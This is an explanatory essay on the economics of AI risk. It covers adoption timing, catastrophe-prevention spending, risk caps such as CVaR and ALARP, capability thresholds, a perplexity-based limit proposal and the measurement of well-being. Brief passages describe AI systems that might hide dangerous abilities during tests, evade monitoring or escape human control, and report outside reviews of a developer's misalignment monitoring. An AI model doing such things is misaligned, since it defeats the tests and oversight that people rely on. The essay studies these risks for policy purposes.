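Suppose an industry produces 100 a year with old methods, growing at 1%, or 110 with AI, growing at 3%. People think there is a 10% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it has about a 10% chance of arriving in any year. An industry that already used AI would have a 50% chance of being stuck with it, and the yearly harm would be one and a half times what the AI produced. With a 5% discount rate, being stuck costs 5,250 in total. The expected loss from adopting now is 10% × 10% × 50% × 5,250, or about 26 a year, while the gain is only 10. (The figures are invented.)

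So the industry waits, and each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one, while AI's advantage grows. After about four years, the estimated chance of disaster has fallen from 10% to 7%, and the gain equals the expected loss.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, an industry should wait about a year longer to adopt AI if AI's output grows at 4% instead of 3%. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes being stuck with it more harmful. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, because most of the benefits come later. Companies that don't pay for all of the damage will adopt AI too early, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each industry according to the potential harm there. If that isn't feasible, governments could ban it in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low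 enough.

In the model, people learn about the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology, and this assumption favours waiting. If they could discover the harms of AI only by using it, they would learn little from a long delay, and small trials would make more sense.

Gans found in another model that rules applied after harm occurs, especially liability, often work better than restrictions in advance. That is a good reason to let companies try things whose damage they could pay for. The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because a company can't compensate people for mass deaths and the courts that would order it to pay might not survive.

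### Prevention for people alive today

The cheapest ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe can pass a cost-benefit test even if the next trillion dollars of spending would fail it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley proposed a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, including vaccine prototypes, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They estimated that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

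Their calculation counts only American lives:

1. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
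4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is well above the cost.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The package would therefore be worth buying even for a government that gave no weight to foreigners or future generations.

When both results are put in the same units, Shulman and Thornley reach a more favourable answer than Jones's baseline because they assume that safety is much cheaper. Their package costs about $1,200 per American and, per dollar, lowers an American's risk of death about 12 times as much as the spending in Jones's baseline. Most of the money goes to biological threats, where people know fairly well what to buy. Up to $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, so their result supports pandemic defence more than it supports any particular AI budget.

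### What changes if future generations count

The case for counting future generations is that extinction would also prevent all later lives. In Jones's models, the death of 10% of the population is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, since each person has the same chance of dying in both. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because the survivors of the first disaster could have children and rebuild.

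Including just one future generation, the same size as the present one, raises Jones's published optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In matched units, it rises from zero to about 5%.

In the growth model, giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. Suppose η is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would live longer too. The second result relies heavily on the choice being now or never, since someone who cares about the next 10,000 years loses very little by waiting 20 years for a safer system.

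*Longtermists*, who give great weight to the distant future, often argue that so many people could live then that even a tiny cut in extinction risk is worth an enormous sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley think a democracy couldn't sustain this, because voters would remove a government that cut pensions and medical care to pay for, say, sealed underground colonies. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and argue that it would reduce the risk by almost as much as the longtermist approach.

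A longtermist can reply that future people have no vote, so what present voters will pay for is weak evidence of what future people are owed. That seems right ethically, but it doesn't help a government that needs to stay in office long enough to reduce the risk. Governments with a shared objective could report the benefits to people alive today first and add a separate figure for future generations. Those that disagree about what future people are owed could then still agree on any measure justified by its benefits to people alive today.

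### Relying on guesses

All of these calculations need a probability for something that has never happened. Shulman and Thornley start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century. Adding Ord's figures for pandemics and nuclear war, they get a combined risk of about 1.85% per decade. They concede that the AI estimates are the most speculative, and that AI researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly. Lashkari lists other possible biases, such as overconfidence, and quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many survey questions came from the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

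A decision often needs only a rough probability. Shulman and Thornley's package breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points, and they think a cut of 0.5 points is the most realistic estimate. An official could doubt most of that reduction and still fund the package. However, the official has to judge how much the package lowers the risk, which is as hard to observe as the risk itself.

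Governments can avoid some of the guessing by choosing measures that also prevent smaller and more frequent disasters. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century, and by one estimate Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley say this would cover the pandemic measures they propose, even without counting the benefit of preventing something worse. For AI, security that stops ordinary theft and fraud might also make it harder to steal a dangerous model. Measures to stop a system from escaping human control are harder to justify this way, because they prevent less everyday damage.

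For people who dislike unknown odds, Lashkari suggests the more cautious approach of judging each policy by the worst probability that seems plausible. If the plausible range for extinction runs from 0.1% to 10%, they would use 10%. This protects against wishful thinking, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever sets the top of the range.

### When the worst case swamps everything else

In many economic models, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. If the probability of such outcomes falls slowly enough as they get worse (a *fat tail*), the expected loss has no limit either. In 2009, in work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that we can't rule this out for unprecedented events, because we have too little experience of them to show that the probability falls faster.

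The utility function −1/c shows how this happens. If normal consumption is 1, utility is −1. If consumption falls to a thousandth of normal, utility is −1,000. A one-in-1,000 chance of that fall creates an expected loss of about 1, which is as bad as losing half of consumption for certain. If consumption could instead fall to a ten-thousandth of normal, at the same odds, the expected loss would be about 10, as bad as losing more than 90% for certain. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how severe a disaster that nobody has seen would be, and the ordinary benefits of AI barely affect it.

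Critics, including the economists William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, replied that the unlimited loss comes from the shape of the utility function near zero, where nobody has evidence. People accept small risks of death every day, so they don't treat dying as infinitely bad. Jones's models likewise treat each death as a finite loss. The loss from extinction is then at most that amount for each person alive, so the expected loss is small if the probability of extinction is small enough.

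The same problem can arise with benefits. In Jones's growth model, if η is 1 or less and AI could bring infinite consumption, any risk of extinction short of certainty is acceptable. Someone who rejects that conclusion because it relies on utility having no upper bound should also be suspicious of results that rely on utility having no lower bound.

Nordhaus also pointed out that Weitzman's reasoning would apply to many unlikely disasters, such as asteroid strikes, and a government can't spend nearly everything it has on each of them. Governments actually spend far less. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimated that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for AI. But the low figure may only show that governments neglect rare disasters. In a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence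 should be a top priority for NASA.

Weitzman accepted that the loss must have some limit, but warned that the answer depends heavily on where the analyst sets it. Counting future generations raises that limit greatly. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means about 8,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. If a trillion future lives also count, the expected loss is about a million lives.

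## Should the worst outcomes be subject to a fixed limit?

A government can set a risk limit instead of weighing the worst possible loss against a policy's benefits, which depends on a guess about that loss. It would then discard every policy that exceeds the limit, however large the expected benefit, and choose the most beneficial of the rest.

### Adding a catastrophe to the two-country example

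In dollars, policy A beat policy B by $228 billion a year. Suppose each policy also carries some chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill 1% of everyone in both countries, or 5 million of their 500 million people. The chance is 2% per decade under A and 0.5% under B. (These figures are invented too.)

A's chance of catastrophe is 1.5 percentage points higher per decade, which means 75,000 more expected deaths per decade, or 7,500 a year. At $10 million a life, the value Jones used, those deaths cost $75 billion a year. A still comes out $153 billion a year ahead, and would stay ahead until its chance of catastrophe passed about 5% per decade. Scaling the value of a life to income would increase A's lead, because the extra risk would then cost only $18 billion a year.

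A limit of 1% per decade rules out A regardless of its benefits. It also rules out the version of A in which the rich country pays the poor one $13 billion, even though that version gave everyone more to consume than B did.

### Ways to write a limit

The limit in the example is a cap on probability:

choose the policy with the highest expected benefit, subject to Pr(L ≥ K) ≤ m

Here L is the loss, K is the smallest loss that counts as a catastrophe, and m is the maximum probability. In the example, K is 5 million deaths and m is 1% per decade.

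A cap takes no account of how far a loss goes beyond K. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does, because it is the average loss across the worst share of outcomes. Bank regulators adopted it for trading losses, since a bank could satisfy a cap on the probability of a large loss while making that loss enormous. If there is only one possible catastrophe, with size K and probability p, the average over the worst share q of outcomes is

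CVaR = K × p ÷ q, or simply K if p is larger than q

A government could require this to stay below a chosen number of deaths. The table uses the worst 1% of decades and adds a version of B with a deadlier catastrophe.

| | Chance per decade | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per decade | CVaR, worst 1% | Within a 1% cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2% | 5 million | 100,000 | 5 million | No |
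| Policy B | 0.5% | 5 million | 25,000 | 2.5 million | Yes |
| B, deadlier | 0.5% | 20 million | 100,000 | 10 million | Yes |

A and the deadlier B have the same expected deaths. The cap allows only the deadlier B, although by CVaR it is twice as bad as A. But if A's chance of catastrophe rose from 2% to 50%, its CVaR would stay the same because the worst 1% of decades would be no worse. A government using CVaR would therefore also need to track the probability of catastrophe.

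British safety law takes a third approach. Employers must reduce risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means they must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. As a formula, a measure is required unless

cost > D × expected deaths prevented × value of a life

With D = 1, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A larger D gives more weight to safety. At a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, British safety officials suggested values of up to 3 for workers and up to 10 for members of the public facing high risks.

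Switching from A to B costs $228 billion a year and prevents deaths valued at $75 billion, so the cost is 3.04 times the benefit. With a factor of 3, a government could narrowly justify staying with A, but with a factor of 10 it would have to switch. Officials usually combine ALARP with a cap. The Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above about one in 10,000 as intolerable for the public, whatever the benefit, and applies ALARP to risks below that.

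### Whether a limit is worth what it costs

A cap has a price even if nobody states it. Choosing B over A gives up $228 billion a year to prevent 7,500 expected deaths, or about $30 million per death prevented. Someone who maximises expected value will object that spending the same money on safety measures that cost $10 million per life saved would save 22,800 people a year.

A cap can even increase expected deaths. If A also brought medical advances that prevented 10,000 deaths a year, and B did not, A would lead to fewer expected deaths than B, but the cap would still rule it out. The cap also allows a 0.99% chance of catastrophe and forbids a 1.01% chance, although nobody can measure the difference.

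The best reply is about who makes the estimates. The people who calculate a project's benefits are often the people who want to build it, and in an expected-value calculation a big enough promised benefit can outweigh any risk short of extinction. With a cap, promising more doesn't help. (It does give them a reason to shade the risk estimate instead, so somebody else should make that one.)

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, found a related problem with scoring policies by a single number. In a simulation, software agents learned to raise a welfare score through heavy automation and very little redistribution, which the score was not meant to reward. A separately enforced minimum for redistribution would have prevented this. This is one researcher's simulation and it concerns inequality, but an official under pressure to raise a welfare total could similarly do so by accepting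 more tail risk.

A fixed limit is also difficult to apply in practice, because it has to cover the total risk from all projects and somebody has to divide it among them. If ten companies each ran a project with a 0.9% chance of catastrophe per decade, each would respect a 1% cap, but together they would create a risk of about 8.6% (assuming the risks are independent).

### Numbers from aviation and nuclear power

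Aviation has had a numerical limit for decades. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years.

Engineers can't wait that long, so they calculate the figure from the known failure rates of the parts. They draw a *fault tree*, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, they happen together once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit.

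The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. In 1989, debris from one failed engine disabled all three hydraulic systems on a United Airlines DC-10, and 112 people died. Aviation rules therefore also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five fields set fixed requirements of this kind for events considered unacceptable and use probability estimates for everything else.

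Nuclear regulators mostly use numbers as targets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of accidental death, which its staff translate into less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Britain's nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people below one in 100,000 a year at each site, and ideally below one in 10 million.

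The 1% cap in the example is much looser. It allows an annual chance of about one in 1,000, which is 100 times the British nuclear figure, for an event that would kill 50,000 times as many people. A government that held AI to the nuclear standard would reject policy B as well as policy A, and would need to find a safer option or go without.

### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the points at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that 27 countries and the EU also announced that they would define such thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. The statement from the Paris summit contained no thresholds.

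Most of the companies chose capability thresholds, levels of ability in an AI system that trigger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but estimates of the risk itself can be too broad for a company to use in setting a limit. A company can't build a fault tree for a model, because training produces billions of numbers instead of parts with known failure rates, but it can test the model's abilities before releasing it.

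The drawback is that an ability is only one of several things that determine the harm. Campos and colleagues propose starting from a stated risk limit and working backwards to a pair of thresholds, one for what the model can do and one for how well the safeguards must work. The arithmetic might go like this, with invented numbers:

chance of catastrophe per year ≈ attempts × share that get past safeguards × chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help

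If there are 20 attempts a year and each has a 1% chance of succeeding once it gets past the safeguards, keeping the yearly risk below 0.1% means that no more than 0.5% of attempts can get past them. If a better model raises the chance of success to 5%, only 0.1% can. Once a government fixes the limit, each gain in capability therefore requires a specific improvement in safeguards. But the required improvement also depends on the number of attempts, which tests of the model don't measure. With 200 attempts a year, the share getting past the safeguards would have to be ten times smaller.

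Companies rarely publish how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria. No company scored above 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Some companies also judged their risks relative to competitors', so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

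The graders work at SaferAI, the organisation behind Campos and colleagues' framework, and took their criteria from that framework, so a company could score badly because it approaches safety differently. However, it is easy to confirm that the numbers are missing, and without them a company sets its risk limit implicitly when it decides that its safeguards are good enough. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the limit through a democratic process, as they do in aviation.

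### What counts as a catastrophe in law

Legislators have begun to define the harm, which is one of the two parts of a risk limit. The table compares California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, with New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it that June and the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Term | How much harm | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control |
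| New York, RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | Critical harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Contributes to a weapon of one of the same four kinds, or acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime for a person |
| EU, AI Act | Systemic risk | A significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, rights or society | Causes harm that can spread at scale because of the abilities of the most capable general-purpose models |

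Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law.

These thresholds are far below the catastrophe in the example. An incident that killed 51 people would meet California's threshold, while Shulman and Thornley reserve the term "global catastrophe" for at least 5 billion deaths. Anyone who combines a probability of "catastrophe" from one source with a limit from another could be confusing events whose death tolls differ by a factor of 100 million.

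A low threshold has advantages, since smaller disasters are more common and regulators can learn from them. But a 1% cap on the chance of an incident with more than 50 victims would be much stricter than a 1% cap on the chance of one with more than 5 million.

The EU definition is broader in that it can include gradual damage to rights or to society that never appears as a single incident. It is narrower about whose harm counts, because it refers to the EU market, whereas the California definition applies to "people" without restricting where they live.

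None of the three definitions includes a maximum probability. California's covers "foreseeable and material" risks. The June version of New York's act would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm. That is closer to a limit, but a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Under the EU's code of practice, companies write their own criteria for what risk to accept.

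### Checking whether a company is within a limit

An auditor can't check whether a country is keeping to a limit by waiting to see if a catastrophe happens. If the auditor initially thought the country was equally likely to be running A or B, ten years without a catastrophe would raise the probability of B to only 50.4%.

Some inputs to a risk estimate are much easier to check than others. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of attempts get past a safeguard, testers need about 600 independent attempts in a row to fail. That takes a few days, though real attackers may think of something the testers didn't. An advanced system might also hide dangerous abilities during a test, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

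Two outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that the broader estimate depends on judgement. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this claim, even though METR had seen some non-public material. METR (2026) posted an original and an updated version of the review in May, and expected Anthropic to revise its report.

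The later review dealt with *misalignment*, in which AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the resulting risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that section in October 2026, and its best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. But METR found the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public report also made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

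An outside auditor with access to confidential evidence can catch a weak argument, which is useful. But METR could not have told a government whether Anthropic was within a 1% limit, because the rating was "low" rather than a number. And if the rating is low mainly because the models can't do much damage, it becomes less reliable with each more capable model.

A government could still set a numerical cap, but it would have to say which estimate must stay under it. If the best estimate for policy B is 0.5% and the plausible range is 0.1% to 3%, B passes on the best estimate but fails on the top of the range. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with a margin of safety, which in effect means using a figure near the top. This gives companies a reason to pay for better evidence, because narrowing the range could get a project approved. But using a high figure could also block a fairly safe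 project for years because nobody knows how to study its risks.

### Limiting capability itself

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit that doesn't require a probability. Their *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable *superintelligence* (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI companies would agree on a series of capability levels, and each company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

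OpenAI's suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first word that actually appears, p₂ to the second, and so on for N words, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. (Models actually predict fragments of words.) Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the *pretraining loss*, which comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text.

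A company could measure this score before anyone used the model, and the score has kept improving in step with abilities that matter. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete. The score also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

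But a perplexity score doesn't show what a model can do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A regulator could therefore set the limit without knowing whether a model at that score could design a pathogen. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they depend on how each company splits up text and what data it uses.

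Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three problems with this one. First, pretraining loss leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on an overall capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

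Kaplan also thought companies could cheat with almost no downside, by changing how they train a model so that its loss gets worse but its abilities don't. A limit on the first stage of training would also push them to do more in the second, where Kaplan sees a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

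Kaplan instead suggests tracking loss alongside a model's abilities after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These three measures are more closely tied to the danger than loss is, though evasion is difficult to measure because the model might also evade the measurement.

Both companies have a commercial interest in which measure governments adopt, but OpenAI's own data support Kaplan's main objection. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so a limit based on perplexity alone would barely have reflected the progress between them. The proposal is also not yet a usable risk limit, because Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

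### Making society harder to hurt

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead emphasise societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. This means preparing for attacks and accidents so that they do less damage, whichever model was involved. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations, which change slowly, will determine how fast it affects the world.

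Narayanan and Kapoor made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so limits on the model do little against fraud. Email filters and bank checks can use more of the context, and they work against fraudsters who use another company's model or no AI at all. The same reasoning applies to pandemics. A limit on frontier AI fails if one developer anywhere ignores it, but vaccines and clean indoor air protect people from any pathogen.

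Resilience could also change the choice between A and B. Suppose better hospitals and faster vaccines cut the deaths from a catastrophe under A from 5 million to 1 million. Expected deaths would fall by 8,000 a year, a benefit of $80 billion a year if each life is valued at $10 million. In the worst 1% of decades, A would then average 1 million deaths, compared with 2.5 million under B without those preparations, so a country could have both A's larger gains and a smaller worst case.

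But this relies on knowing roughly what the catastrophe will be. Hospitals and vaccines would do little against an AI system that escaped human control and got around people's attempts to stop it. Other industries became safer largely by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that this might not be possible with AI, because some harms could be global or irreversible and AI abilities could improve faster than anyone builds defences. A company can release several new models in the years it takes to build a vaccine factory.

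Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate its own research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is about whether it will. If organisations' slowness to adapt also holds back the most dangerous uses, there is time to build defences, and a capability limit would mostly delay benefits. But if a system could do catastrophic damage before organisations had adapted, a limit would give them time to do so.

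A government that is unsure which of these is right could combine them by allowing a more capable class of models only after specific defences had passed a test. For a biological threat, the test might require laboratories to identify an unfamiliar pathogen and produce a working vaccine candidate within a set number of days. No equivalent test exists yet for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, so the case for limiting capability directly is strongest for that threat.

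## How can AI's effect on well-being be measured across countries?

A risk limit only rules out some policies. To rank the rest, a government has to measure how much good each one does. The examples so far have mostly used consumption. Officials could instead use GDP, consumer surplus, the value of a statistical life, life satisfaction or a dashboard of indicators, but AI makes all five harder to interpret.

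### Gross domestic product

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year, measured mostly at market prices. Statistical offices publish it every quarter under common rules. People in richer countries tend to live longer and get more schooling. The Cato Institute's *GDP Good Actually* defends GDP as one of the most reliable indicators of well-being because it correlates with many things people care about besides money.

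GDP is a poor measure of how free AI tools affect well-being. Suppose a family pays a tutor $100 a month, then switches to a free chatbot that works just as well. If the family spends the $100 on restaurant meals instead, GDP stays about the same, although the family now has both the tutoring and the meals. The tutor may have lost most of their income, and GDP doesn't show that either.

Trammell and Jones (2026) show in *When GDP Misleads* that an invention can lower GDP in the long run. Suppose people consume only food, and farms become 5% more productive every year, so GDP grows by 5% a year forever. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and musicians become only 1% more productive each year. As food gets cheaper, people spend more of their money on concerts, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. People are better off, but GDP ends up far lower than it would have been without music. AI could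 have a similar effect if it makes some things so cheap that most spending moves to goods and services it can't provide.

GDP can also record the value in the wrong country. A chatbot's users might live in Kenya while its owner books the revenue in Ireland.

### What people would accept to give up AI

Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Sales figures don't measure it, so economists estimate it with online choice experiments. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, picked at random, and answered yes or no.

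One answer reveals little about one person, but the share of people who refuse each amount traces out a demand curve. The researchers fitted a curve that can be written as

share who refuse $p = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ m)^β)

Here m is the median value, the offer that half of users would refuse, and β sets how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The average value is the area under this curve. Someone who values the tools at $30 a month refuses every offer up to $30 and accepts anything higher, so adding up the share of users who refuse at each dollar amount gives the average.

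Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, gives results from a survey at the end of 2024. About 56% of users refused $1, 42% refused $20 and 12% refused $400, and the average value was $98 a month. For the whole United States, that comes to

82.3 million users × $98 × 12 months = $97 billion a year

American revenue from these tools was only about $7 billion that year, according to the newspaper article by Collis and Brynjolfsson quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Later surveys gave higher totals, and the latest comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*

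| Survey | Average value per month | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $98 | 82.3 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | Slightly lower than in March | More than in March | $183 billion |

These totals depend heavily on a minority of users. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11.50. If everyone valued the tools at that median, the national total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The cap on offers also affects the total, because 12% of people refused even $500. If they would all have refused $1,000 too, the average would be $60 higher (12% of the extra $500) and the total would be about $255 billion.

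The AI surveys were also hypothetical, so nobody had to go without a chatbot. Collis reports that people's valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when the stakes were real as when they were hypothetical. This suggests the AI figures could be too low, though AI tools may not follow the same pattern.

The surveys count only users, which is a bigger problem for a shared objective. If a fraudster finds AI useful, the total includes the fraudster's gain but not the victim's loss. A student might want $50 to give up AI for a month mainly because classmates would still have it. If they all gave it up together, each might lose very little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge leaving out such side effects, good or bad, as well as companies' profits.

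A dollar's worth to someone depends on their income, which also complicates comparisons between countries. Collis reports an earlier study that valued ten digital goods, such as social media, at $2.5 trillion a year across the countries it covered, including $1.29 trillion for Americans and $13 billion for Romanians. But where GDP per person was 1% higher, users' valuations were only about 0.68% higher. If that pattern held, someone with a twentieth of an American's income would value the goods at about an eighth as many dollars as the American would, but at 2.6 times as large a share of income. A world total in dollars would not reflect this unless it used equity weights.

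### Working backwards from the value of a life

Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes this example from Trammell and Jones, who wanted a measure that would capture new things that no amount of money could buy before.

Their method uses the value of a statistical life. Someone deciding how much to pay for safety compares everything they would lose by dying with what a dollar is worth to them:

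value of a statistical life = lifetime well-being ÷ value of one more dollar

Economists can estimate the left-hand side from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. They can't observe what a dollar is worth to someone, but they can infer how fast it changes from interest rates, because people save until a dollar spent now is worth as much to them as a dollar plus interest spent later. That gives

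growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + discount rate − interest rate

Between 1940 and 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by about 6.0% a year before adjusting for inflation. With a discount rate of 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, lifetime well-being grew by 2.3% a year, to about seven times its 1940 level. Another method of estimating the value of a life gives a fivefold rise, while calculations based on consumption alone give only about a doubling.

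In principle this measure covers everything that makes life worth living, including cleaner air, political freedom and whatever AI adds, but it is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising the interest rate used by one percentage point lowers the estimated growth in well-being by one point a year. Trammell and Jones found that using a rate four points above the rate on short-term government debt would turn the rise in well-being since 1940 into a fall of more than half. With their preferred inputs, estimated well-being fell by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, a period that includes the internet and the smartphone. Well-being could have fallen, but errors in the inputs seem at least as likely an explanation. People may also pay more to avoid death for reasons unrelated to enjoying life, such as losing their belief in heaven.

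The method is even less useful for comparing countries. Many poor countries have few good studies of pay in dangerous jobs, so analysts often take the American value of a life and adjust it for local income. A well-being estimate based on that would mostly repeat the income figures.

### Asking people about their lives

The most direct method is to survey people. Surveys usually have people picture a ladder, with the worst possible life for them at 0 and the best at 10, and choose the step they are on now. According to *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026), 85% of rich countries with an official well-being framework use life satisfaction. The answers can reflect loneliness or fear of losing a job, which consumer surplus leaves out.

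There is decent evidence that people in different countries understand questions about life satisfaction in a similar way. *Life satisfaction around the world* (2025), by Viren Swami and colleagues, tested a multi-question scale on almost 57,000 people in 65 countries and found that it measured largely the same thing regardless of nationality, language, age or gender. But the ladder is a single question, so a monk's 8 and an entrepreneur's 8 may still mean different things. Comparing how answers change within each country avoids part of that problem.

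Comparisons over time have a different problem, which is that people's standards may change. In many countries, average answers have stayed flat through decades of economic growth, a pattern known as the *Easterlin paradox*. Suppose a woman rated her life 6 in 2016 and 6 again in 2026, but now says her life in 2016 was a 4. She may have got used to better conditions and feel no happier than before, in which case she is misremembering 2016. Or her life may feel two points better, but she now rates it more strictly because the best life she can imagine has improved.

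Prati and Senik explored the second explanation, *rescaling*. They used people's ratings of their own past to put old and new answers on one scale, allowing for faulty memory. On that scale, American well-being rose roughly in line with GDP from the 1950s to the early 2000s. The adjustment also makes sense of strange results such as Ukraine's, where average life satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018 despite the Russian invasion. The adjusted series shows a large fall.

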